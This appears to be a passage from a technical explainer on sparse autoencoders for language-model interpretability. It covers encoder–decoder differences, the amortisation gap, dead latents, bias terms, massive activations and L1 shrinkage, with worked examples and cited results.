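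The activation function relaxes the requirement somewhat, because ReLU removes negative interference on latents that should be off, and a threshold can also remove small positive interference.

### Tied and untied weights

An autoencoder has tied weights if its encoder matrix must equal the decoder's transpose throughout training. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied them in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Tying the weights almost halves the number of parameters and gives each latent a single direction. Bricken and colleagues kept the two matrices separate.

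They found that trained encoders differed from their decoders in much the same way as in the two-column example. Latents with similar decoder columns, such as the several latents for base64 text, had encoder directions that tilted away from each other, which reduced the interference between them.

Neel Nanda measured the difference across a whole dictionary in his replication of their work. He found a median cosine of 0.5 between a latent's encoder direction and its decoder column, excluding latents that almost never fired. The values formed two groups, around 0.5 and 0.75. Two unrelated directions in that layer's 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the encoder and decoder directions are clearly related but far from identical.

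Interference may not explain the whole difference between the encoder and the decoder. An encoder direction can have a component in a direction where activation vectors hardly vary. This component lowers the encoder direction's cosine similarity with the decoder column but barely affects when the latent fires.

A latent has an encoder direction, which is used to detect it, and a different decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The effect of steering depends on which of the two is used.

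Matching pursuit has less need for separate encoder weights. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) describes it as a tied TopK autoencoder that selects its latents one at a time. A trained encoder can only build a fixed correction for overlap into its weights, whereas matching pursuit computes the correction for each input by subtracting what it has already selected. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses no learned encoder. Its dictionary consists of stored activation vectors, and matching pursuit finds the coefficients.

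### What a single pass loses

The amortisation gap is the difference between the activations an encoder computes and the best ones a search could find. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every input.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that one matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linear function cannot, in general, recover the sparse values. Their theorem covers vectors of n values with at most K nonzero entries, where K is at least 2, compressed into d dimensions. It assumes d is less than n but large enough for a search to recover the values. The encoder still fails on some of these vectors because its pre-activations span at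 most d dimensions, while the possible sparse vectors span n. The theorem concerns all such vectors, so an encoder could do well on the combinations that are common in real data.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more intuitive reason. In its model, each latent is independently on or off, and the input is the sum of the active latents' decoder columns plus Gaussian noise. If a latent's column overlaps with another but isn't parallel to it, the exact probability that the latent is on can't be computed from any single dot product with the input.

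Their illustration is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely, so the lawn is weaker evidence for the sprinkler. A single fixed weighting of lawn and roof cannot capture this dependence for every combination. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where whether a latent fires also depends on the other pre-activations.

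The scaling formulas in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) suggest that, in theory, a non-linear search needs about 920 dimensions for a million concepts with 100 active at once, while reading out each concept linearly needs about 20,000. These figures are rough because they ignore unknown constant factors. A sparse autoencoder falls between the two methods because it applies a non-linear function, but only after a single linear map.

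#### Tests with known answers

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data made by compressing 16 sparse values, three of them nonzero, into eight dimensions. They scored each method by the correlation between its activations and the true ones. When they gave every method the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and optimising the activations separately for each input scored higher still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding beat the standard encoder by more than 10%.

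The nonzero values came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. An encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output negative values, which would put it at a disadvantage against sparse coding for a reason unrelated to the number of steps.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a better search could repair a trained autoencoder. They kept its decoder and replaced the encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's own output. Neither version recovered the true activations meaningfully better, because the decoder's learned columns pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no search can correct. When FISTA used the true columns instead, a classifier using its output reached about 97% accuracy on combinations of features that were absent from the training data, even with 10,000 features.

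The two sets of results are compatible, because O'Neill and colleagues saw the benefit of better search when the dictionary was correct. A poor encoder may still contribute to a poor dictionary, since training adjusts the dictionary's columns according to the activations the encoder finds. But the search method is not the only obstacle. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA during training, the learned dictionaries were good for up to about 500 features and poor for 5,000 or more.

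#### Tests on language models

For real language models, researchers have to use indirect measures. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents and 406 million training tokens. The first was the standard encoder, and the second had a hidden layer between the input and the latents. The third was the locally competitive algorithm, an iterative method in which active latents suppress others that overlap with them.

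For 500 latents from each, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of when the latent fires. A second instance of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which of several new texts would activate the latent. The score combines how many activating texts the second instance found with how many of its predictions were right.

| Encoder | Relative squared error | Average L0 | Dead latents | Median explanation score |
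|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring values below 0.00001 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with the extra layer had a lower error with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain. The iterative method had a higher error but used about half as many latents, so its error is hard to compare with the others. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised the iterative method for this scale, and the high score of the encoder with the extra layer needs further investigation.

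Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful encoder might find features that the language model cannot extract. O'Neill and colleagues consider this view too restrictive, because the activations come from several rounds of attention and MLP computation. Their test shows that a stronger encoder does not necessarily produce less interpretable latents. It does not address Bricken and colleagues' worry, because a latent can be easy to explain even if the language model does not use it.

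Later tests of iterative methods gave mixed results. Chanin trained matching-pursuit autoencoders with 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. According to Vafaii and colleagues, these gave better reconstructions than ordinary encoders, but their latents were worse at detecting known concepts and training took much longer. Chanin advised against the method as a first choice for practical interpretability. Vafaii and colleagues also review *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026), in which extra ISTA steps after the encoder improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the latents detected concepts. On another model, Pythia-160M, iterative inference made the latents more selective.

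Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a small benefit from FISTA on Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers on the model's activations for eight text datasets. The classifiers' average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA and a dictionary of 16,384 columns, compared with 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder. Classifiers trained on the original activation vectors averaged 95.6%, so 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points gained only recovered accuracy that the TopK autoencoder had lost.

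The largest reported gains come from Vafaii and colleagues, whose method, BeFOND, has no encoder and finds the activations in ten steps. They trained it on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 524,288 latents and 50 million tokens. Its best single latent detected concepts with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the best ordinary autoencoder trained on as many tokens. They also tested whether changing the latents could alter one attribute of an entity and leave the others intact. BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best ordinary autoencoder.

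However, BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns, making larger updates to columns that are rarely active. A comparison method that used iterative inference but trained its decoder with the standard Adam optimiser scored 75.1% and 0.685. Both figures are below those of the ordinary autoencoders, so iterative inference alone does not explain BeFOND's results.

Current evidence suggests that the encoder's single pass has a real drawback, but replacing it in a trained autoencoder does little to make the latents more useful. Methods that also change how the dictionary is learned get better results, but they need more computation for each input.

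### How latents die

During encoder training, a latent can also stop firing on all inputs and then receive no training signal that would revive it. A search over fixed columns does not have this problem.

For a latent that fires, the gradient of the training loss with respect to its activation is

λ − 2 (x − x̂) · v_j

Training lowers a latent's activation unless the dot product of its decoder column with the remaining error is above λ/2. A latent whose column matches little in the data gets weaker almost every time it fires, until its pre-activation is negative on all inputs.

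When a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, the slope of the ReLU is zero, so the encoder direction and encoder bias get no gradient. The gradient for the decoder column is −2 f_j (x − x̂), which is also zero because f_j is zero. Only an indirect change, such as a shift in the decoder bias that the encoder subtracts, can make the latent active again. TopK has no penalty that weakens latents, but a latent that is never among the k largest still gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

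In Nanda's replication, about 60% of the dictionary's latents were close to this state, firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. Their encoder directions were nearly identical (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average direction), but their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. A second autoencoder with a different random seed found almost the same encoder direction. Nanda could not explain what the direction represented. Removing these latents hardly affected the reconstruction.

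#### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents. At intervals during training, they found latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to point along inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The new encoder direction has a large dot product with such an input, so the latent fires again and receives a gradient. They report that this allowed a dictionary of the same size to represent more features.

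#### Starting from the transpose

Gao and colleagues used two remedies that do not require resets. The first is to start the encoder as the decoder's transpose and then train the two separately. A short calculation suggests why this helps. Early in training the reconstruction is close to zero, so, ignoring the decoder bias, the remaining error is roughly x itself. If a single latent with a unit column then fires with activation f_j, the squared error changes by

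f_j² − 2 f_j (x · v_j)

If the encoder direction equals the decoder column, f_j is x · v_j and the error changes by −f_j². The latent reduces the error as soon as it fires, so training tends to keep it. If the encoder direction and the decoder column are unrelated random directions, x · v_j is close to zero on average even when the latent fires, so the error changes by about +f_j². Training then weakens the latent before its column has become useful. The decoder's transpose is therefore a good initialization for the encoder, although the encoder should move away from it during training.

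#### A loss for the dead latents

The second remedy adds a term to the training loss. After computing its normal reconstruction, x̂, the autoencoder uses only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the remaining error, x − x̂. The extra term measures the error in this second reconstruction. The dead latents therefore receive gradients that move them towards parts of the input that the other latents do not reconstruct.

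Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without any remedy. With both remedies, only 7% (about 1.1 million) were dead in their autoencoder with 16 million latents, compared with the 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for their largest autoencoder. The two autoencoders also differed in activation function and language model, so the remedies may not account for the whole difference.

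These figures depend on what counts as dead. Gao and colleagues used the same criterion as Templeton and colleagues. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens would meet it about 37% of the time, if its firings were independent, yet would fire about 4,000 times over the 40 billion tokens used in training. Some latents counted as dead may therefore represent very rare features.

Keeping every latent alive does not guarantee a better dictionary. Sun and colleagues propose giving each group of latents its own encoder, as a compromise between one shared encoder and a separate search for each input. Vafaii and colleagues report that this design left no dead latents on Gemma, but that its latents were worse than a standard autoencoder's at detecting known concepts.

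## The bias terms

The decoder bias b_dec and the encoder bias b_enc have different effects. Some designs subtract b_dec from the input as well as adding it to the reconstruction. In these designs, researchers also call it the pre-encoder bias.

### The decoder bias

When no latent fires, the decoder outputs its bias, b_dec. The average activation vector is often far from zero. The decoder bias can supply this average, so the latents only have to describe how each token's activation differs from it.

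Without b_dec, some latents have to supply the shared part on every token. In the example with three latents, b_dec was (1, 1), and the input (3, 1) needed only latent 1, at an activation of 2. With b_dec set to zero and the same columns, it needs an activation of 3 on latent 1 and 1 on latent 2, so L0 rises from 1 to 2 and the penalty from 2λ to 4λ. The input (1, 1), which needs no latents with the bias, now needs two. Latents that supply the shared part fire on nearly every token, so their activations give little information about any particular one.

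The best decoder bias is not exactly the average input. If we hold the activations fixed, the squared error is lowest at

b_dec = mean(x) − Σ mean(f_j) v_j

The latents' activations are never negative, so their contributions have an average of their own, and the bias has to leave room for it.

The latents contribute little useful at the start of training, so the starting value of b_dec matters more then. Gao and colleagues start it at the geometric median of a sample of activation vectors, and training can then change it. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the vectors in the sample. Each vector pulls on it equally hard at any distance, so a few extreme vectors barely move it. Suppose one coordinate is 1 on 99 tokens and 1,001 on the hundredth, while the other coordinates are constant. The mean of this coordinate is 11, but the geometric median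 is 1.

### Subtracting the decoder bias from the input

Subtracting b_dec from the input adds no expressive power when b_enc is free, because an encoder without the subtraction can use b_enc − W_enc b_dec as its bias. In the example with three latents, b_enc was zero, and the equivalent bias without the subtraction is (−1, −1, 1.4). For the input (3, 1), both versions give pre-activations of 2, 0 and −1.2.

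Subtracting b_dec from the input can still change how training goes. Without the subtraction, a small change δ in an encoder direction changes the latent's pre-activation by δ · x, and part of this change is the same on every token. If the average activation vector has length 50, a change of 0.01 along it raises the latent's pre-activation by about 0.5 on every token, and the encoder bias has to change to cancel the shift. With the subtraction, the same change in the encoder direction has almost no effect on the average pre-activation, provided b_dec is close to the average activation vector.

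Subtracting the average activation also changes how often latents fire at the start of training. For example, suppose the activations have 100 coordinates, an average vector of length 50, and a standard deviation of 1 around that average in every direction. If the encoder directions are random unit vectors and b_enc is zero, the average pre-activation varies across latents with a standard deviation of about 5. Roughly 27% of the latents average above 3 and fire on nearly every token, and another 27% average below −3 and almost never fire. With the average subtracted, every latent initially fires on about half of the tokens.

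Bricken and colleagues subtract b_dec and report that in toy models the bias terms were "quite important to the autoencoder's performance". That remark covers all the bias terms together, so it is weak evidence for the subtraction in particular. Later designs differ on which biases they keep:

| Design | Pre-activations |
|---|---|
| ReLU, Bricken and colleagues | W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc |
| ReLU, Templeton and colleagues | W_enc x + b_enc |
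| JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues | W_enc x + b_enc |
| TopK, Gao and colleagues | W_enc(x − b_dec) |

In the last row, the subtraction is not redundant, because there is no b_enc to replace it. The constants −W_enc b_dec depend on only d free numbers, which also serve as the decoder's output bias, so they cannot set a separate threshold for each of the n latents. Separate thresholds matter less for TopK, since a latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the k largest.

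### The encoder bias as a threshold

Under ReLU, latent j fires when the dot product of its encoder direction with the (centred) input exceeds −b_j, where b_j is its entry in b_enc. A negative bias therefore works as a threshold, but it also lowers every activation above the threshold by the same amount.

Suppose that, before the bias, a latent's pre-activation is 0.3 when its feature is absent and 2.0 when it is present. The 0.3 could be interference from an overlapping feature. If the correct activations are 0 and 2.0, the decoder column has length 1 and the feature is present on 1% of tokens, the latent's average squared error depends on its bias as follows:

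| Encoder bias | Activation when absent | Activation when present | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.0891 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.0009 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.0025 |

A bias of −0.3 removes the false positives but also lowers the activation to 1.7 on tokens where the feature is present. This is worthwhile here because the feature is rare, so the false positives would affect 99 times as many tokens as the underestimate.

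A longer encoder direction can correct the underestimate, but only for one strength of the feature. Multiplying the direction by 2/1.7, or about 1.18, and lowering the bias to −0.35 gives the correct activations of 0 and 2.0. With the same settings, a true strength of 1 gives an activation of 0.82, and a true strength of 4 gives 4.35. The L1 penalty lowers activations further. JumpReLU avoids the trade-off with a separate learned threshold.

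### Setting the encoder bias by firing rate

The encoder bias also controls how often a latent fires. If a latent's pre-activations without the bias followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a bias of −2.33 would make it fire on 1% of tokens and a bias of −3.09 on 0.1%. With an L1 penalty, researchers influence this rate only indirectly, through the constant λ.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, set the rate directly with a method called bias adaptation. Their autoencoder uses one direction per latent for both encoding and decoding, with a learned output scale, and it subtracts a pre-encoder bias. Gradient descent on the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, trains everything except b_enc. Every 50 training steps, a separate rule compares each latent's recent firing rate with a target:

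- If the latent fires more often than the target, the rule lowers its bias by a small fraction of its largest recent pre-activation, though never below −1.
- If the latent fires on fewer than one token in a million, the rule raises its bias, though never above 0. The size of the step depends on the largest pre-activations of the other latents in its group.
- Otherwise, the bias stays the same.

For the latent in the table, the rule would start from a bias of 0, where the latent fires on every token. Suppose the target firing rate is 2% and each adjustment lowers the bias by one tenth of the largest pre-activation. That pre-activation is 2.0 at first, so the first adjustment lowers the bias to −0.2, which leaves pre-activations of 0.1 and 1.8. The second lowers it by another 0.18, to −0.38. The latent now fires only on the 1% of tokens that contain its feature, and the adjustments stop. Its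 activation on those tokens has fallen to 1.62, slightly lower than necessary, because the rule is based on firing rates and doesn't take reconstruction error into account.

The second part of the rule is also a remedy for dead latents, because it does not need a gradient.

A single target activation rate would suit some features and not others, since a common word appears far more often than a rare animal. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the latents into groups with different targets, a method they call Group Bias Adaptation. By default, they use ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%, each about 0.6 times the one before.

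#### The recovery guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method recovers the true features of data that really are sparse sums. With high probability, every feature ends up with at least one latent whose direction is almost parallel to it, after a number of training steps that does not grow with the number of features. The theorem concerns large numbers of features and makes several assumptions:

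- The feature directions are independent random vectors with normally distributed coordinates.
- Each input contains only a few features, and any two features rarely occur together.
- All features are similarly common, and each is strong on enough of its inputs.
- The autoencoder has enough latents, and its encoder bias lies in a certain range.

The simplified version has no groups, and its encoder bias is the same fixed number for every latent. The proof therefore does not cover the adjustment rule. Chen and colleagues justify the fixed bias by showing that pre-activations stay close to a normal distribution during the few steps they analyse, so a fixed bias is enough to set the firing rate.

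The limit on features occurring together looks hard to meet in real text. For m features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain another must be well below 1/√m, which is 0.1% for a million features. If a model has one feature for base64 text and another for digits in base64, every input with the second also contains the first. In simulations with 256 features, where 1/√m is about 6%, the share of features recovered fell sharply as the overlap approached that value.

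The theorem also requires a very wide autoencoder, with roughly m(1/p)^s latents for a target firing rate p and s equally strong features per input. With p at 1% and s at 3, that is a million latents for each feature, but the simulations succeeded with only a few per feature. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to an assumption that the latents do not affect one another during training. In practice, once a latent has learned a feature, it removes that feature from the remaining error, so other latents are less likely to learn it too.

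The permitted range for the bias helps explain why the method uses groups. The firing rate the bias produces must be higher than the feature's own frequency but lower than about the square root of that frequency. For a feature that appears in one input in 10,000, the rate must be between 0.01% and about 1%, and the upper limit can be lower in high superposition. When Chen and colleagues made half of the simulated features rarer than the rest, the version with one target missed many of the rare features once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest. The version with groups still recovered a good share of them when they were less than 0.1 times as common.

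#### Tests on a language model

Chen and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 66,000 latents on MLP outputs from three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. They compared Group Bias Adaptation with TopK, an L1 penalty and bias adaptation with a single target, and used JumpReLU as the activation function throughout. At the same share of active latents, Group Bias Adaptation had about the same reconstruction error as TopK and a lower error than the other two.

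The paper describes the method as nearly tuning-free because its results changed little with the number of groups and the lowest target. This held only with about ten or more groups and a high enough top target. A top target of 5% gave a higher error, and the paper recommends 10% to 50%.

Group Bias Adaptation found the same directions across random seeds more consistently than TopK did, but the L1 penalty was more consistent than either in three of the four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33) on two measures of activation strength, so they give little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

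### Centring and normalising the inputs

Researchers often transform the activation vectors before passing them to the autoencoder, most simply by subtracting the average vector μ of the training data. If the autoencoder also subtracts b_dec and adds it back, μ and b_dec appear only as the sum μ + b_dec, so centring changes where training starts but not which solutions are possible.

Centring can also mean subtracting from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, which differs from token to token. Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders do this, then divide the vector by its length.

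Dividing each activation vector by its length makes all tokens count about equally in training. Otherwise, a vector ten times as long as another can contribute a hundred times as much squared error for the same relative error. The original length has to be stored separately, and the reconstruction multiplied by it before it can replace the activation vector in the language model. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply all vectors by one constant, which keeps the differences in length between tokens.

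After centring the vectors, whitening rotates them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Directions in which the activations vary little then count as much as directions in which they vary a lot.

### Massive activations

The choice of transformation matters most when a few tokens have extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates. Early MLP layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention.

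Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect of massive activations in the middle layers of ten language models. The first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most, accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

#### Why a constant bias is not enough

A constant bias moves every activation vector by the same amount, so it cannot reduce the differences between them. In the earlier example, one coordinate was 1 on 99 tokens and 1,001 on the hundredth. Subtracting the mean gives −10 and 990, and subtracting the geometric median gives 0 and 1,000. The variance is 9,900 either way. A bias would remove the extreme value only if it were the same on every token.

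Delisle and Tan's results fit this argument. Their autoencoders receive inputs with the mean already subtracted and also learn a b_dec, and the problems described below still appear.

In some models, a bias that depended on the token's position might be enough. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along the main direction with its overall average, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with the average for the token's position left the loss at 3.93. In GPT-2, the extreme values occur mainly at the first token, and without that token the direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share stays at 99.7% without the first token, and even replacing the component with the average for each position raises the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

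#### What the latents learn

The latents therefore have to reconstruct the main direction, which they can do in many ways. If this direction is (1, 0) and the input is (100, 0), one latent with the column (1, 0) and an activation of 100 reproduces the input exactly. Two latents with the columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reproduce it, each with an activation of about 83.3, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK with k of at least 2 doesn't favor either solution, and different random seeds can lead to different columns.

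The pair of latents also looks more important than it is. Removing one of them breaks the cancellation and leaves an error of 66.7 in the second coordinate, where the input was zero. Such latents rank near the top when researchers sort latents by how much removing each one raises the language model's loss.

Delisle and Tan found this pattern in trained TopK autoencoders with k = 64. Each had between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with the main direction, about 1% of its live latents. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on a token with massive activations had decoder columns with some alignment to that direction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a run with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Two latents match if their decoder columns have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

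The main direction also makes reconstruction error look small. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance, so the autoencoders can explain 99.96% of the total while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

An L1 penalty changes which solution is best. In the example, the activations of the two latents add up to 166.7, while the single aligned latent has an activation of 100, so the penalty favours the single latent. On GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across seeds from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in error or L0. The same coefficient may not work in other training setups, however. In another set of GPT-2 runs, which also clipped large gradients, it left only about 53 latents alive.

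#### The bypass

Delisle and Tan propose keeping the main direction out of the autoencoder altogether. If v is a unit vector along it, they subtract (v · (x − μ)) v from the centred input, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the removed part back at the end:

x̂ = μ + b_dec + W_dec f + (v · (x − μ)) v

The last term acts like a bias with a fixed direction and a size that varies by token. The language model still receives this component, and replacing it with its average raises Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

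The table gives results for five of the ten models. "Recurring" is the share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run.

| Model | Variance along main direction | Unexplained outside it, standard | Unexplained outside it, bypass | Recurring, standard | Recurring, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
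| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

The large improvement in reconstruction is specific to Qwen-2.5-7B. The bypass also reduced the damage that the reconstructions do to the language model's predictions by 44% on Qwen, but by at most 11% on the other models tested. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but this explains little of the gain on Qwen, because the autoencoder kept 99% of its improvement with 63 active latents instead of 64.

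The rest of the dictionary changes less than the top of the ranking. With the bypass, the share of all live latents that recur in another run stays between 44% and 68%. The average accuracy of classifiers that use 20 latents to label texts changes by less than one percentage point. Delisle and Tan get most of the benefit without retraining an existing autoencoder by excluding latents aligned with the main direction from the ranking. Between 77.5% and 96% of the top 50 then recur.

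They also compared the bypass with the usual transformations, measuring the unexplained variance outside the main direction on a smaller set of texts:

| Training method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 64 latents | 13.7% | 32.3% |
| Bypass, 63 latents and one extra number | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Each vector centred on its own mean and scaled to length 1 | 13.8% | 47.4% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 19.6% |

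Whitening does as well as the bypass on this measure, but it raises the total error on Qwen to 2.4 times that of the standard autoencoder. Scaling each vector to length 1 makes Qwen's reconstructions worse.

Another option is to leave the extreme tokens out of training. The resulting autoencoders reconstruct ordinary tokens about as well as the standard ones in GPT-2, but they fail badly on the excluded tokens. This problem affects at least one public suite, Qwen-Scope, whose developers removed activation vectors with extreme lengths from the training data. Delisle and Tan found that Qwen-Scope's reconstructions in an early layer of Qwen3-8B had a larger total error than always predicting the average vector. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors reduced the unexplained variance to 21–24%.

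## ReLU with an L1 penalty

Training a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty is an older and simpler way to make latents sparse than adjusting the encoder bias, as Chen and colleagues did. ReLU can output exact zeros, and the penalty raises the loss when latents are active, so training pushes more of them to zero.

### How the penalty produces zeros

*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) points out that ReLU has an advantage among common activation functions because it produces exact zeros. A sigmoid only approaches zero. But training an autoencoder on reconstruction error alone doesn't favor zeros. Suppose the autoencoder has two latents for every coordinate of x, with one decoder column along the positive axis and the other along the negative axis. If the encoder is the decoder's transpose and the biases are zero, one latent in each pair equals the coordinate when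 it is positive, and the other equals its absolute value when it is negative. The reconstruction is perfect, but for a typical vector with 512 coordinates, 512 of the 1,024 latents are active, and they only repeat the neurons' values.

The L1 penalty discourages this solution. For example, if a feature's direction has length 1 and equal coordinates on all 512 neurons, each coordinate is about 0.044. The paired latents need a total activation of about 22.6 to reproduce the feature, so the penalty is 22.6λ. A single latent with its column along the feature needs an activation of 1, so the penalty is λ. A penalty on the squared activations would be the same for both solutions, because the squares add up to 1 in each case.

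The penalty can also drive an individual latent to zero. Its slope is λ for any positive activation, however small, so it pushes every active latent down at a constant rate, and only the reconstruction error counteracts it. If the latent's column reduces the error too little, training lowers the pre-activation until it is negative, and ReLU then outputs zero. A squared penalty, λf², has a slope of 2λf, which shrinks with the activation, so it reduces activations without making them exactly zero.

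This constant push may also explain why the latents that almost never fired in Nanda's replication had nearly identical encoder directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes that these latents never developed useful decoder columns, so training kept lowering their activations. Some neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset, and subtracting b_dec leaves a consistent nonzero value on them. An encoder direction with weights of the opposite sign on these neurons lowers the pre-activation on every token, just as a more negative encoder bias would. Training therefore moved the encoder directions of all the failing latents the same way.

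The L1 penalty was not always the standard choice. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) found it in only a few papers on sparse autoencoders, although it was already common in sparse coding. Several other papers instead trained each hidden unit towards a small average output, such as 0.05.

### Why training does not minimise L0 directly

Researchers want to reduce L0, but ordinary gradient descent cannot minimise it. A latent adds 1 to L0 whether its activation is 0.01 or 5, so a small change in the activation leaves L0 unchanged. The slope is zero everywhere except where the latent switches between off and on, and there it is undefined. Adding λ times L0 to the loss of a ReLU autoencoder would therefore give the encoder the same gradients as adding no penalty.

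*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the L1 penalty as an approximation to L0. However, an activation of 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as an activation of 1 under L1, but the same amount under L0. Training can therefore lower the L1 penalty by making activations too small, even when the decoder columns have fixed length.

### Shrinkage

The size of the error is easy to calculate for one latent. Suppose its decoder column has length 1, the input contains a of this direction and nothing else, and the biases contribute nothing. With an activation of f, the squared error summed over coordinates is (a − f)², so the loss is

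(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ. Setting it to zero gives

f = a − λ/2

or f = 0 if a is below λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the best activation is 1.75. An accurate activation of 2 has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 1. Lowering it to 1.75 adds an error of 0.0625 and reduces the penalty to 0.875, for a total loss of 0.9375.

This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage, or feature suppression. The table shows its effect at λ = 0.5, with a squared penalty of the same strength for comparison.

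| True size a | Activation with L1 | Share of true size kept | Activation with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 87.5% | 1.33 |
| 10 | 9.75 | 97.5% | 6.67 |

The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so weak features lose the largest share. The same effect occurs in the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. The subtraction causes both the shrinkage and the selection, since it reduces large values and sets small ones to zero.

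In this calculation, the best activation does not depend on how often the feature occurs. If the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, both parts of the average loss are multiplied by p, so the same activation minimizes it.

The size of the shortfall depends on how the loss measures error. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) divides the squared error by d, the number of coordinates in the activation vector, which raises the shortfall to λd/2. For the paper's autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a small language model with d = 512, even a λ as small as 0.002 gives a shortfall of 0.512.

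Overlap between active latents also changes the shortfall. In the earlier example with three latents, reconstructing the input (2, 0) required activations of 1.75 and 1.25 on two columns with a dot product of −0.6. Minimising the full loss lowers both activations by 1.25λ, rather than the 0.5λ expected for orthogonal columns. The two columns partly cancel each other, so lowering both activations together adds less reconstruction error for the same reduction in penalty.

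### Measuring shrinkage

One test for shrinkage is to compare the lengths of the reconstructions with those of the inputs. Wright and Sharkey found that in every layer of Pythia-70m except the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs. But shrinkage may not account for the whole difference, because an autoencoder that misses part of each input will usually produce shorter reconstructions even without shrinkage. If it misses 20% of the squared length, for example, its reconstructions will be about 89% as long as the inputs.

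Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), use a measure that allows for this. Their relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which to divide all reconstructions to make the average squared error as small as possible. It works out as

γ = mean(‖x̂‖²) / mean(x̂ · x)

A γ of 1 means no overall rescaling would help, and a γ below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. For the latent with a true size of 2 and an activation of 1.75, γ is 1.75² / (1.75 × 2), or 0.875. Dividing the activation by 0.875 restores the true size of 2.

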